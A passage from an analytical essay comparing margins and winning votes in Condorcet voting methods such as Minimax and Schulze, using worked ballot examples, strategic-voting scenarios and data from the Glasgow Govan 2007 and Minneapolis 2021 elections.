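| Largest group that prefers any one rival, majority or not | 55 | 60 | **45** |
| Voters who prefer at least one rival | **55** | 60 | 85 |
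| Largest majority overridden, minus its opponents | **10** | 20 | 25 |

The top row is Minimax with winning votes and the bottom row is Minimax with margins. The third row amounts to plurality voting. Only 15 voters put C first, so the other 85 preferred someone else.

The second row is probably the most literal reading of the argument, and it can reject a Condorcet winner. Suppose 40 voters rank only P, 31 rank Q>R, 24 rank R>Q and 5 rank R>P. Q is the Condorcet winner, beating P by 55 to 45 and R by 31 to 29. But 45 voters prefer P to Q, whereas at most 40 prefer any one rival to R, so a rule that minimized the largest number of voters who prefer any one rival would elect R.

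Supporters of winning votes therefore need to distinguish voters who are outvoted, such as forty who lose a contest 60–40, from voters who are overruled, such as forty who win 40–15 and still don't get their way. The distinction is reasonable, and anyone who wants to elect every Condorcet winner needs something like it.

Some voters lose whichever way a contest is decided. Electing C instead of B goes against 40 voters, while electing B instead of C goes against 15, so overriding B's victory puts 25 more people on the losing side than respecting it would. Overriding C's victory over A goes against 55 voters instead of 45, a difference of only 10. The margin is this difference in the number of people who lose out. Weighting by winning votes counts all 55 voters against electing A but ignores the 45 who would lose out if C were elected instead.

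One could answer that a majority has a claim to get its way and a minority doesn't, so only broken claims count. This is consistent, but it leads to the jump at a tie, where a single vote takes a side from no claim to a full one. Schulze doesn't use the argument to defend winning votes in particular, and he calls margin and ratio the most intuitive measures of strength.

### Defeats with more than half of all voters behind them

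A better argument concerns absolute majorities. A defeat backed by more than half of all voters always has more winning votes than a defeat that isn't. Minimax with winning votes therefore elects a candidate who has no absolute majority against them in any contest, if there is one. Under Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method with winning votes, if an absolute majority prefers x to y, y can win only if a chain of absolute majorities leads from y to x.

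Margins guarantee neither. In the standard example, C is the only candidate without an absolute majority against them, yet margins elect A.

Absolute majorities matter because the voters who expressed no preference could not have reversed them. Suppose a voters prefer the winner of a contest and b prefer the loser, out of n voters in all. If everyone who was silent about the pair sided with the loser, the winner's margin would be

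a − (n − a) = 2a − n.

Since n is the same for every pair, ranking defeats by winning votes is the same as ranking them by this worst case.

| Victory | Silent voters | Margin if all side with the loser | Actual margin | Margin if all side with the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| C over A | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B over C | 45 | −20 | 25 | 70 |

The actual margin is always halfway between the two extremes, so using margins means assuming that the silent voters would have split evenly. Winning votes are a cautious measure.

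Caution helps if voters have opinions they didn't write down. Filling in a truncated ballot can raise a pairwise count but never lower it, so a candidate who loses to another by an absolute majority could not have been the Condorcet winner on fuller ballots. In the standard example, this rules out A and B, so only C could have been the Condorcet winner if the 45 A voters had ranked everyone.

There is even some reason to think C would have beaten both A and B if the A voters had given a second choice. Suppose the candidates stand on a left–right line and voters prefer whoever is closer to them. The candidate in the middle is then nobody's last choice. Forty voters put A last and 15 put B last, so C must be in the middle. The A voters, at one end, would all rank C second, and C would beat B by 60 to 40 and A by 55 to 45.

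This is the strongest point in favor of C, but it relies on an assumption about the voters that the counts can't confirm. With complete ballots from the 45 A voters:

- If at least 36 preferred C to B, C would be the Condorcet winner.
- If between 31 and 35 did, there would be no Condorcet winner, but Minimax would elect C with either weight.
- If exactly 30 did, A and C would tie.
- If fewer than 30 did, A would win.

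So C needs more than two-thirds of the A voters. C would probably get them if the candidates do stand on a line, but probably not if the A voters resemble the 55 who compared B and C, only 15 of whom preferred C. If the A voters have no preference between B and C, they have no hidden opinions to protect.

The argument also supports only part of the order that winning votes produce. With 100 voters, winning votes rank a 45–44 victory above a 40–15 victory, even though neither has an absolute majority. Adding 20 blank ballots to the standard example would leave no absolute majorities, because 60 is exactly half of 120, but winning votes would still elect C. Someone who cares only about absolute majorities could rank defeats by an absolute majority first and use margins for the rest.

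### Woodall's plurality criterion

Under Woodall's plurality criterion, candidate b should not win if fewer voters rank b at all than rank candidate a first. In Schulze's formal version, ranking b means preferring b to at least one other candidate, so a place at the bottom of the ballot doesn't count. In 1994 Woodall called the property "rather weak" and doubted that anyone would seriously consider a rule that failed it, but in 1996 he observed that most Condorcet methods in the literature seem to fail it.

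In the standard example, the criterion rules out B, since 45 voters put A first and only 40 rank B above anyone, but it allows either A or C to win. The two weights give different results in another election with 90 voters, where 40 rank only A, 15 rank only B, and 35 rank C first and B second.

| Candidate | Defeat | Margin | Winning votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | by B, 50–40 | 10 | 50 |
| B | by C, 35–15 | 20 | **35** |
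| C | by A, 40–35 | **5** | 40 |

Minimax with margins elects C. This violates the criterion, because only 35 voters rank C while 40 put A first. A also beats C head to head. Minimax with winning votes elects B, whom 50 voters rank.

Schulze proves that his method satisfies the criterion with winning votes. Suppose F, the number of voters who put *a* first, is greater than T, the number who prefer *b* to at least one other candidate.

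1. Everyone who puts a first prefers a to b, so N(a,b) is at least F. Everyone who prefers b to a is among the T voters, so N(b,a) is at most T. Therefore a beats b, with at least F winning votes.
2. Any path from b back to a must begin with a victory by b over some candidate. At most T voters prefer b to that candidate, so the path has a strength of at most T.
3. Since F is greater than T, the direct path from a to b is stronger than any path back. So a finishes ahead of b, and b can't win.

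With losing votes as the measure of strength, the proof uses the last step of the path instead. That step is a victory over a, and at least F voters oppose it because they rank a first. At most T voters oppose a's victory over b, so a's victory over b is stronger than the last step.

The proof fails for margins because a victory with few supporters can have a large margin. In the 90-voter election, the path from C to A consists of C's 35–15 victory over B and B's 50–40 victory over A. With winning votes, the first victory limits the path's strength to 35, below the 40 for A's direct victory over C. The margins of the two victories are 20 and 10, so the path has a strength of 10 by margin, twice that of A's direct victory.

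Ranked Pairs and Split Cycle with winning votes satisfy the criterion for the same reason: no chain of victories starting from b can be strong enough to cancel a's victory. The online voting service CIVS offers a version of Ranked Pairs that orders the defeats without using margins.

Minimax with winning votes satisfies the criterion when there are three candidates, but not always when there are more. Suppose 100 voters choose among A, B, X, Y and Z:

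| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 31 | A |
| 10 each | B>X>Y>Z, B>Y>Z>X, B>Z>X>Y |
| 13 each | X>Y>Z, Y>Z>X, Z>X>Y |

X, Y and Z beat one another in a cycle, each by 46 to 23, and all three beat A by 69 to 31. B loses to A by 31 to 30 and to each of the others by 39 to 30. Minimax elects B because B's worst defeat has 39 winning votes, fewer than any other candidate's, even though 30 voters rank B at all and 31 put A first. The Schulze method can't elect B, because B beats nobody and so has no path to anyone.

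Losing votes also satisfy the criterion under the Schulze method, so the criterion does not single out winning votes. With losing votes as the weights, A wins both the 90-voter election and the standard example. Someone who objects to C's victory in the 90-voter election can therefore reject margins there without accepting C's victory in the standard example.

### Rejected or merely unranked

The criterion is most convincing if leaving a candidate unranked means rejecting them. Woodall notes that this may depend on the instructions printed on the ballot. If the instructions say to rank only acceptable candidates, 55 of the 90 voters have rejected C. If they say that unranked candidates tie for last place, many of those 55 may just have had no view about where to rank C.

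Margins treat the blanks as ties, and electing C is then easier to defend. The 15 voters who rank only B haven't chosen between A and C. If 11 of them preferred C and 4 preferred A, C would beat A by 46 to 44 and be the Condorcet winner.

It also matters whether there is anyone at the bottom for voters to rank C above. Suppose a fourth candidate, D, enters the 90-voter election and everybody agrees that D is the worst. The ballots allow ties, so the voters write:

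| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 40 | A > B = C > D |
| 15 | B > A = C > D |
| 35 | C > B > A > D |

All 90 voters now rank C above someone, so the criterion no longer rules C out. Yet nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C, so the contests between them have the same counts as before. It is odd for C's right to win to depend on the presence of a candidate whom nobody wants, though a supporter of the criterion could say that voters have given C some approval by ranking C above D.

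Woodall also proves that no rule can satisfy the criterion, always elect a Condorcet winner, and never harm a candidate when additional voters rank that candidate first. The last condition is essentially positive involvement. His proof uses 30 voters, of whom 11 rank A>B, 7 rank only B and 12 rank only C.

- A can't win, because only 11 voters rank A and 12 put C first.
- If B won, two more B>A ballots would make A the Condorcet winner, beating B by 11 to 9 and C by 13 to 12. B would lose because of ballots that put B first.
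- If C won, five more C>B ballots would make B the Condorcet winner, beating A by 12 to 11 and C by 18 to 17. C would lose in the same way.

Every candidate's victory would break one of the three conditions. Minimax with margins elects A, which violates the plurality criterion. Minimax with winning votes elects B, which violates positive involvement. Anyone who insists on electing Condorcet winners must accept one of these violations. The plurality criterion applies to the ballots already cast, whereas positive involvement protects voters from regretting that they turned out. Neither seems clearly more important unless we know what the blanks mean.

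### One ballot among two thousand

Laatu's example is a hard test for the arguments based on overruled voters and absolute majorities. Its 1,000 A>B ballots, 1,000 C>D ballots and single D>B ballot produce these results:

| Victory | Count | Winning votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| D over A | 1,001–1,000 | 1,001 | 1 |
| D over B | 1,001–1,000 | 1,001 | 1 |
| B over C | 1,001–1,000 | 1,001 | 1 |
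| A over B | 1,000–1 | 1,000 | 999 |
| C over D | 1,000–1 | 1,000 | 999 |

A and C tie. Minimax, Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method all elect D with winning votes. With margins, Minimax leaves A and C tied for first place.

If the aim is to overrule the fewest voters, D is the right choice. Electing D overrules the 1,000 voters who prefer C to D, and electing A would overrule the 1,001 who prefer D to A. But 1,000 voters support electing A over D, and only one supports electing D over C. Electing D therefore overrules one fewer voter, but it goes against an almost unanimous preference among those who compared C and D.

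The argument from absolute majorities also supports D. An absolute majority is now 1,001 of the 2,001 voters, and D is the only candidate without one against them. D could therefore have been the Condorcet winner on complete ballots, but only if all 1,000 A>B voters preferred D to C. Woodall's criterion has no bearing on this case, because 1,001 voters rank D and no candidate has more than 1,000 first places.

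*"Winning votes" versus "margins"* agrees with Laatu that winning votes behave dubiously here. Schulze's perturbation condition helps explain why. Under this condition, a candidate should be among the tied winners exactly when a ballot of arbitrarily small weight could make that candidate the only winner. Before the D>B ballot arrives, A and C are the tied winners. With winning votes, a D>B ballot weighing one-thousandth of a vote is enough to elect D, even though D was not one of the tied winners.

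Schulze proves that his method satisfies the condition with margins. If a candidate isn't among the winners, some rival has a stronger path to that candidate than the candidate has to the rival, and the strengths differ by at least one vote. A ballot of weight ε can change each strength by at most ε, so it can't close the gap if ε is less than half a vote. This limit doesn't hold with winning votes, because of the jump at a tie.

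## How voters can exploit each weight

The arguments so far assume that the ballots are honest. But in the standard example, the 45 ballots that rank only A could come from honest voters who have no preference between B and C, or from strategic voters who prefer C to B but left C off to help A.

Theorems by Gibbard and Satterthwaite from the 1970s show that no reasonable voting method is completely safe from strategic voters, so it is more useful to ask which tactics work under each weight, how many voters they take, and what happens when they fail. Green-Armytage's *Voting methods* distinguishes burying (ranking a rival lower than you honestly would) from compromising (ranking a tolerable candidate higher). Voters can do either by tying two candidates or by reversing them. If everyone submits a complete ballot, a reversal has the same effect under margins and winning votes. The effects can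 differ when the tactic involves a tie or a blank, or when other voters have left candidates unranked.

### Leaving a rival off the ballot

Suppose the 45 A voters sincerely hold A>C>B. C then beats A by 55 to 45 and B by 60 to 40, so C is the Condorcet winner. If the A voters leave C off their ballots, C loses 45 votes against B, and B beats C by 40 to 15. The ballots now match the standard example, in which Minimax elects A with margins and C with winning votes.

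| Ballots of the 45 A voters | B against C | Winner, margins | Winner, winning votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rank A>C>B | 40–60 | C | C |
| 31 rank only A, 14 rank A>C>B | 40–29 | A | C |
| All rank only A | 40–15 | A | C |
| 16 rank A>B>C, 29 rank A>C>B | 56–44 | A | A |

With margins, 31 truncated ballots are enough to elect A, because they give B a lead of 11 over C, and C leads A by only 10. With winning votes, truncation can turn C's victory over B into a defeat, but that defeat weighs only 40, because leaving candidates off a ballot never adds a vote for anyone. To elect A with winning votes, at least 16 of the A voters have to falsely rank B above C.

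Under Minimax, Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method, winning votes prevent voters who prefer A to the Condorcet winner C from electing A by truncating their ballots, provided that everyone has a complete sincere ranking and nobody else truncates. More than half of the electorate still ranks C over A, while less than half supports any new defeat of C. A's worst defeat is therefore heavier than C's, so Minimax can't elect A. Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method could elect A only through a chain of absolute majorities from A to C, and no absolute majority prefers anyone to C. Electowiki's *Maximize Affirmed Majorities*, a page about a version of Ranked Pairs that uses winning votes, lists "truncation resistance" among the method's properties.

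The protection weakens when other voters have left candidates off their ballots. Fishburn and Brams (1984), in *Manipulability of voting by sincere truncation of preferences*, proved that no rule that always elects a Condorcet winner is immune to truncation. Suppose the 45 A voters are sincerely indifferent between B and C, and 21 C>B>A voters join them, which makes B the Condorcet winner. If those 21 rank only C, B loses to A by 60 to 40, and C wins under either weight. The proof above doesn't apply because only 40 of the 121 voters rank B above C. With winning votes, the 21 could also elect C by not voting, which is the failure of positive involvement that Ding and colleagues describe.

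Truncation can also backfire with margins. Suppose 46 voters rank A>B>C, 5 rank B>A>C, 5 rank B>C>A and 44 rank C>B>A. B is the Condorcet winner. If the 46 rank only A, there is a cycle:

- B beats A by 54 to 46.
- A beats C by 51 to 49.
- C beats B by 44 to 10.

Minimax with margins now elects C, the last choice of the voters who truncated, while minimax with winning votes still elects B. So a campaign that wants to use truncation under margins needs to know how its candidate would do against each of the others.

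The tactic can also work when there is already a cycle. Suppose that of 33 voters, 9 rank A>B>C, 8 rank B>C>A, 7 rank C>A>B, and 3 each rank A>C>B, B>A>C and C>B>A. A beats B by 19 to 14, B beats C by 20 to 13, and C beats A by 18 to 15, so A wins under either weight. If the three B>A>C voters rank only B, C's lead over A grows from 3 to 6, while A's lead over B stays at 5. B then wins under margins, but A still wins under winning votes. For B to win under winning votes, two of those three voters would have to rank A below C.

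People have argued about this difference on the Election-Methods mailing list, where Schulze says his method was first discussed publicly in 1997 and 1998. Supporters of winning votes argue that a campaign could more easily persuade people to stop after their first choice than to rank candidates in a false order. That seems plausible, because a truncated ballot contains no false statement and many voters stop early anyway. Under margins, C would lose the victory even if the 45 A>C>B voters stopped at A only because they were in a hurry.

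Defenders of margins reply that a tactic under one weight has a counterpart under the other. In the standard example, 22 of the A voters could rank B second and 23 could rank C second. This produces almost the same margins as 45 blanks and elects A under winning votes, but it requires 22 people to misstate their preferences.

### Inventing a preference

Suppose the 45 A voters really are indifferent between B and C. Their honest ballots list only A, and C wins under winning votes. If each of them instead flips a coin to decide whether to rank B or C second, A wins about 98% of the time.

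The A voters risk nothing by flipping coins here, because the worst outcome is that C wins, and C would have won anyway. They would do even better if all 45 ranked B second, because B would then beat C by 85 to 15 and A would be certain to win. Coins are useful when the voters don't know which false preference would help.

An even split helps A because it adds the same number of votes to both sides of the contest between B and C. The same candidate still wins that contest, but with more winning votes, while A's defeats keep their weights. Under Minimax, this can increase the largest defeat of one of A's rivals but not A's. If B and C are almost tied, though, a slightly uneven split can reverse the result and produce a new Condorcet winner. Apart from that risk, using winning votes as weights gives every indifferent voter a reason to invent a preference.

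Margins don't reward coin flipping in this example, since A wins for certain if the 45 leave B and C blank.

| The 45 voters' view of B and C | Winner on honest ballots | Tactic | Winner after the tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| C is better | C under either weight | Rank only A | A with margins, C with winning votes |
| No preference | A with margins, C with winning votes | Flip coins | A about 98% of the time under either weight |

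Margins can reward voters for withholding a preference, while winning votes can reward them for making one up. Closer inspection of the ballots can't prevent both, because 45 ballots that list only A could come from voters who are indifferent among the other candidates or from voters who are hiding a preference.

If voters from every party flip coins to rank candidates they consider equal, winning votes at worst turns into margins, which gives its advocates some comfort. But if only one party's supporters do this, that party has an advantage over voters who honestly left a blank.

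### Burying the main rival

Truncation and coin flips both leave A in first place and change how the ballot ranks the other two. In the next example, from Green-Armytage, voters lie about where they rank the candidate most likely to beat their favorite. Of the 100 voters, 46 sincerely favor A and 44 favor B, and all 90 of them rank C last. The other ten favor C, with five ranking A second and five ranking B second.

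In an election where A beats B by 51 to 49 and both beat C by 90 to 10, A wins. But if the 44 voters who rank B>A>C switch to B>C>A, C beats A by 54 to 46. This creates a cycle in which A's victory over B is the weakest by both margins and raw vote counts, so B wins.

The scheme works only if at least 42 of the 44 B voters switch. With 41, A and B would tie for first place, and with 40, A would tie C head-to-head, remain undefeated and win. Leaving A unranked isn't enough, because if the B voters rank only B, A still beats C by 46 to 10.

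The A voters can respond by ranking only A, which removes 46 votes from B's victory over C and reduces it from 90–10 to 44–10. With winning votes, this becomes the weakest defeat in the cycle, so C wins, and the B voters get their last choice instead of their second. With margins, B still leads C by 34 while A leads B by only 2, so B wins as the B voters planned.

| A voters' ballots | B voters are sincere | B voters bury A |
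|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | A | B |
| A only | A | B with margins, C with winning votes |
| A > C > B | A | C |

Electowiki's *Minimal Defense criterion* describes a property, proposed by Steve Eppley, that makes this response reliable. If more than half of the voters rank y above x and rank x above nobody, x must not win. Here 51 voters prefer A to B. Five of them vote C>A>B and already rank B last, so once the other 46 rank only A, the criterion rules B out. Electowiki lists the Schulze method with winning votes among the methods that satisfy the criterion. Under that method, no path from B can be as strong as A's victory over B, because 51 voters support that victory and at most 49 now rank B above anyone.

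The criterion guarantees only that B loses. In this example C wins, whom the A voters like least. If the A voters knew that the B voters were going to bury A, they would do better to rank B second so that B wins. Their threat to rank only A works by changing what the B voters do, so the B voters have to hear about it and believe it before the election. If fewer than 39 of the 46 A voters rank only A, B still wins, and if exactly 39 do, B and C tie.

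On the other hand, the A voters don't need to know whether anyone is planning a burial. If the B voters are sincere, A still beats B by 51 to 49 and C by 90 to 10. The A voters don't need to know who is ahead, either. If B were leading A by 51 to 49, B would still be the Condorcet winner after the A voters truncated.

Under margins, the A voters can also use a harsher defense by ranking A>C>B. If the B voters bury A, this also elects C, provided at least 40 of the 46 A voters do it. But if B turns out to lead A by 51 to 49, the same ballots elect A, so the defense becomes a burial. The B voters would have good reason to see it as an attack and prepare one of their own. If both sides rank C second, C beats A by 54 to 46 and B by 56 to 44, and so becomes the Condorcet winner even though 90 voters like C least.

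Green-Armytage points out in *Cardinal-weighted pairwise comparison* that defenders are unlikely to know whether a burial will happen until everyone has voted, so they need a defense that does little damage if it proves unnecessary. He proposes asking voters to rate the candidates as well as rank them, and weighting each victory by how strongly its supporters feel. That would make the burial fail in this example, but it requires ratings, which ranked ballots don't contain.

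Ranking only a favorite can backfire, even with winning votes. It is safe here because the A and B voters don't need each other's second choices to keep C out. In the earlier election with 46 A>B>C, 5 B>A>C, 5 B>C>A and 44 C>B>A, B is a compromise between A and C. If the 44 C voters rank only C, A beats B by 46 to 10 and C by 51 to 49, so under either weight their last choice, A, wins instead of B.

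### When winning votes make burial easier

Because the 46/44/5/5 election starts with complete ballots, the burial itself works equally well under both weights. Blanks on other people's ballots can make it much easier under winning votes. Suppose L is on the left, M is in the middle and R is on the right:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 21 | L |
| 21 | L > M > R |
| 3 | L > R > M |
| 3 | M > L > R |
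| 26 | M > R > L |
| 26 | R > M > L |

The 21 voters in the top row have no preference between M and R. M beats L by 55 to 45 and R by 50 to 29, so M is the Condorcet winner. R beats L by 52 to 48.

If only six of the 26 R voters switch to R>L>M, L beats M by 51 to 49. The winning votes against L, M and R are now 52, 51 and 50, so R wins because it has the fewest against it. R loses to M by 21 votes, but that defeat has a weight of only 50 because 21 voters express no preference between R and M.

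With margins, M still wins, because M's new defeat is by only 2 votes. R voters cannot elect R this way, however many of them switch, because R's 21-vote defeat remains larger than L's 4-vote defeat. If eight or more switch, they elect L, their last choice.

The M voters can defend themselves here as well. If three of the 26 M>R>L voters leave R off their ballots, R's victory over L shrinks to 49–48. L's only defeat then has 49 winning votes, and L wins instead of R. But those M voters rank L last, so they also depend on the R voters taking the threat seriously. A burial that needs only six people would be easier to keep secret than one that needs 42, and the M voters have no reason to prepare for a burial they don't know about.

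Under either weight, a burial that would otherwise succeed can elect the candidate everyone likes least if other voters bury too. *"Winning votes" versus "margins"* describes an election with three serious candidates, who have 37, 32 and 31 first preferences, and a fourth whom all 100 voters consider the worst. Suppose the largest group favors C, who is the Condorcet winner on sincere ballots. The supporters of A and B can take the victory from C by ranking the worst candidate second. If C's supporters do the same, the worst candidate beats A by 68 to 32, B by 69 to 31 and C by 63 to 37. Margins and winning votes then both elect the worst candidate, who is now the Condorcet winner and has no defeats to weigh.

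### Abandoning a favorite

Voters may also compromise by moving a less-preferred candidate to the top of their ballots. Green-Armytage notes that this never helps under Condorcet methods when the sincere ballots produce a Condorcet winner. Voters who prefer another candidate x to that winner already rank x higher, so raising x further can't change the contest between the two. Compromising can help when the sincere ballots produce a cycle.

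*"Winning votes" versus "margins"* gives an example with 20 voters:

| Voters | Sincere ranking |
|---|---|
| 9 | B > C > A |
| 6 | C > A > B |
| 5 | A > B > C |

A beats B by 11 to 9, B beats C by 14 to 6, and C beats A by 15 to 5. B wins under either weight because B's defeat is the weakest. The six C voters rank B last and would rather have A.

| Ballots of the six | A against B | B against C | C against A | Winner, margins | Winner, winning votes |
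|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C > A > B | 11–9 | 14–6 | 15–5 | B | B |
| C = A > B | 11–9 | 14–6 | 9–5 | B | A |
| A > C > B | 11–9 | 14–6 | 9–11 | A | A |

(The page misprints A's lead over B as 3 in the middle case, but it is 2, and the result doesn't change.)

The six voters can elect A under winning votes while keeping C tied for first on their ballots, but under margins they have to rank A above C. This could matter to a small party, whose supporters might be willing to rank a major candidate equal to their favorite but not higher.

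Voters can exploit the two weights differently because a single voter can change the margin by more than the winning votes. If a voter who ranked C above A ties them instead, C's winning votes and margin over A both fall by one. If the voter ranks A above C instead, the winning votes still fall by one, but the margin falls by two. Richard, a contributor to the Election-Methods list, describes half the margin as the number of votes that would have to change sides to reach a tie.

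With complete ballots, gaps between margins are twice as large as gaps between winning votes. In the example, C's victory over A exceeds A's victory over B by four winning votes, so five of the six C voters must tie C and A to make C's victory the weaker one. The gap in margins is eight, so nine voters would have to tie them, but there are only six C voters. If the voters reverse C and A instead, five are enough under either weight.

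Ranking candidates equally can also fail under winning votes if too few voters do it. In a similar election with 8, 6 and 5 voters in the three groups, Warren Smith of the Center for Range Voting had three of the six C voters tie C and A. C then beat A by 11 to 5, and A beat B by 11 to 8. An online calculator still elected B, and Smith concluded that equal ranking was too weak. But the two victories are tied at 11 winning votes, so if a fourth C voter ties C and A, C's victory over A falls to 10 votes and A wins.

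The advantage can also go the other way when other voters rank candidates as tied. Suppose 8 voters rank B>C>A, 29 rank B=C>A, 31 rank C>A>B and 32 rank A>B>C. A beats B by 63 to 37, C beats A by 68 to 32, and B beats C by only 40 to 31, so C wins under either weight. The 32 A>B>C voters prefer B to C. The table shows how many of them must change their ballots to elect B.

| New ballot | Needed with margins | Needed with winning votes |
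|---|---|---|
| A = B > C | 18 | 24 |
| B > A > C | 9 | 13 |

If exactly 18 of the A voters are willing to act, they can elect B under margins while keeping A in joint first place. Under winning votes, they have to drop A from first place. *A salvage idea that failed* describes a smaller version with 11 voters and concludes that it defeats both weights. But under margins, equal ranking by the two voters in that example does bring B level with C, though it doesn't make B the sole winner.

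Neither weight removes the incentive to abandon a favorite. According to *Typical simple example of how "strategic exaggeration can pay"*, Kevin Venzke showed that every Condorcet method sometimes rewards voters for doing so, whether or not the ballots allow ties.

### How often abandonment is necessary

*"Winning votes" versus "margins"* also reports that, in elections with a cycle, the only compromise that works is full abandonment 74% of the time with margins and 67% of the time with winning votes. *Puzzles about or related to Voting & Democracy* describes the model, which has three candidates and a very large number of voters, each equally likely to cast any of 12 ballots. Six of these ballots are complete rankings, and the other six tie two candidates for first or last place.

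About one in 19 of these elections has a cycle, so the two percentages amount to about 3.9% and 3.5% of all elections. The choice of weight therefore makes a difference in roughly one election in 270.

Even that comparison depends on how many people change their ballots, and the definition specifies only "some" voters who share a favorite. With a million voters, about 83,000 would cast each of the 12 ballots, while the typical margin between two candidates would be around a thousand votes or less. If all 83,000 voters with the relevant ranking tied their top two candidates, their second choice would easily beat both rivals under either weight. The 74% and 67% must therefore describe smaller groups, and groups of a different size could give different figures.

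*Probabilities of "favorite-betrayal lesser-evil" (FBLE) situations in 3-candidate ranked-ballot elections*, on the same website, covers complete ballots without ties, where the weights agree. It finds cycles in 8.78% of random elections, and voters can benefit from abandoning a favorite in virtually all of those with cycles. In both models, voters choose rankings at random, so every contest is close and every group is large. In political elections, voters' opinions tend to be related and groups tend to differ in size, which could change both how often cycles occur and how many people can exploit them.

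### What simulations have tested

The available simulations don't show which weight gives strategic voters more opportunities, though more realistic ones could. Darlington (2018), in *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*, found that Minimax picked better winners than 11 other voting systems in computer simulations, but a rule can pick good winners and still be easy to manipulate.

Venzke simulated strategic voting with 1,000 trials for each method, all using one scenario in which voters were spread along a left–right line. Jameson (2011) used the results on the Election-Methods list to argue for simple methods outside the Condorcet family. One scenario can't establish how margins and winning votes compare in general, especially since the elections above show that the comparison depends on which voters leave which candidates unranked.

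The closest calculation concerns rules that give points for positions on the ballot. Kamwa (2021), in *To what extent does the model of processing sincere incomplete rankings affect...*, calculates how often truncation benefits voters under three ways of scoring candidates left off a three-candidate ballot. The pessimistic model gives these candidates no points, the averaged model gives each the average of the points they would have received if ranked, and the optimistic model gives each the points for the next available position. Kamwa assumes a large electorate with sincere complete rankings and treats every possible division of the voters among the six rankings as equally likely.

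Truncation never helps voters under the optimistic model when the rule adds up points in a single round. It helps them more often under the pessimistic model than under the averaged one. Under the Borda count, the pessimistic model is equivalent to adding raw counts and the averaged model to adding margins. Margins therefore make helpful truncation less common under Borda, even though they make it easier in the standard example under Minimax. Kamwa's calculation doesn't cover winning votes, because the Borda count doesn't discard the losing side's votes.

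A simulation comparing margins with winning votes under Minimax would have to specify how many voters leave candidates unranked because they are indifferent, how many do it to help a favorite, and how many would rank those candidates at random if someone suggested it. These assumptions could determine the result. Strategic truncation under margins is the larger danger if most voters who leave candidates unranked have real preferences among them, but if most are indifferent, winning votes give more people a reason to report preferences they don't have.

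## How often the choice has changed a winner

Ding and colleagues applied Minimax to recorded ballots from four collections of elections, once with margins and once with winning votes, and counted how often the winners differed. The winners could differ only in elections without a Condorcet winner.

| Collection | Elections | Average number of voters | No Condorcet winner | Different winners among those |
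|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Voting polls | 657 | 9 | 133 | 3% |
| CIVS polls | 22,477 | 27 | 6,050 | 9% |
| PrefLib political elections | 364 | 44,578 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| US ranked-choice elections | 458 | 74,840 | 2 | 1 of 2 |

Stable Voting and CIVS are websites where people set up their own polls, and PrefLib is an online library of preference data. The table uses data from December 2024 for the first three collections. In a March 2026 revision of the paper, 205 Stable Voting polls have no Condorcet winner, and the share with different winners is still 3%.

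The winners differed in about 2.4% of all the CIVS polls, 0.6% of the Stable Voting polls, one of the 364 PrefLib elections and one of the 458 American elections.

### Why the percentages are hard to compare

The political collections contain only three cases without a Condorcet winner, and margins and raw vote counts produced different winners in two of them. That result is statistically compatible with a long-run rate of disagreement anywhere from about 9% to 99%. The political data are better evidence that elections without a Condorcet winner are rare. The University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government also concludes that a rule for resolving cycles would seldom be needed.

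The online polls provide many more cases, but in polls with nine or 27 voters, a single ballot can easily tie or reverse a contest. Andrew Myers, who runs CIVS, found that 83% of its nonpolitical polls with at least 10 votes had a Condorcet winner, compared with 98.8% of those with at least 300, according to Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion*.

Small polls can also lack a Condorcet winner because of a tie. If two candidates tie head-to-head and beat everyone else, both are undefeated, and Minimax elects both under either weight. These polls count toward the 6,050 even though the choice of weight can't change who wins them. If many of the 6,050 are like this, the choice changes who wins in well over 9% of the polls where every candidate loses at least one head-to-head contest.

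The political comparison has a different weakness. In the two elections where the weights produce different winners, people voted under other rules and might have filled in their ballots differently under Minimax.

### Glasgow Govan, 2007

The PrefLib case is the Govan ward in Glasgow's 2007 council election. PrefLib's *Glasgow City Council (00008)* (2013) contains the ballots from all 21 wards, and Govan is the only one without a Condorcet winner. Allison Hunter of the Scottish National Party and two Labour candidates, Stephen Dornan and John Flanagan, each beat the eight other candidates, but the three formed a cycle.

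These are the 9,560 valid ballots with the other eight candidates removed:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 2,521 | Hunter |
| 1,657 | None of the three |
| 1,645 | Dornan > Flanagan > Hunter |
| 1,051 | Flanagan > Dornan > Hunter |
| 768 | Flanagan |
| 681 | Dornan |
| 486 | Hunter > Dornan > Flanagan |
| 381 | Hunter > Flanagan > Dornan |
| 190 | Flanagan > Hunter > Dornan |
| 180 | Dornan > Hunter > Flanagan |

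They produce one defeat for each candidate:

| Candidate | Defeat | Margin | Winning votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dornan | by Hunter, 3,578–3,557 | **21** | 3,578 |
| Flanagan | by Dornan, 2,992–2,390 | 602 | **2,992** |
| Hunter | by Flanagan, 3,654–3,568 | 86 | 3,654 |

Minimax elects Dornan with margins and Flanagan with winning votes. Ranked Pairs, Schulze and Split Cycle would do the same, because no one outside the cycle beats anyone in it.

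About 59% of the voters ranked at most one of the three, though many of them may have ranked other candidates. The largest group, 2,521 voters, ranked only Hunter of the three and so expressed no preference between the two Labour candidates. Dornan's victory over Flanagan therefore has the fewest supporters of the three victories, even though it has by far the largest lead.

The choice of weight would not have changed who was elected to the council. Glasgow used the single transferable vote, a proportional system, to fill four seats in the ward. According to the count in *Council election 2007 Glasgow Govan*, Hunter had 2,694 first preferences, above the quota of 1,913. Flanagan, Dornan and a third Labour candidate, Shaukat Butt, took the other seats, so all three members of the cycle won. In a single-seat contest, Labour would probably have nominated only one candidate, and this cycle would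 not have occurred.

### Minneapolis Ward 2, 2021

The Minneapolis election is a better test because it filled only one seat. Five candidates ran under instant-runoff voting. Guy Gaskin and Tom Anderson were eliminated first, leaving Yusra Arab, Cam Gordon (the Green incumbent) and Robin Wonsley Worlobah (a democratic socialist). Gordon was eliminated next, and Worlobah beat Arab by 4,056 votes to 4,037.

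McCune and McCune (2021), in *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election*, give the 8,915 ballots that rank at least one of these three:

| First choice | Second choice | Voters |
|---|---|---|
| Arab | Gordon | 908 |
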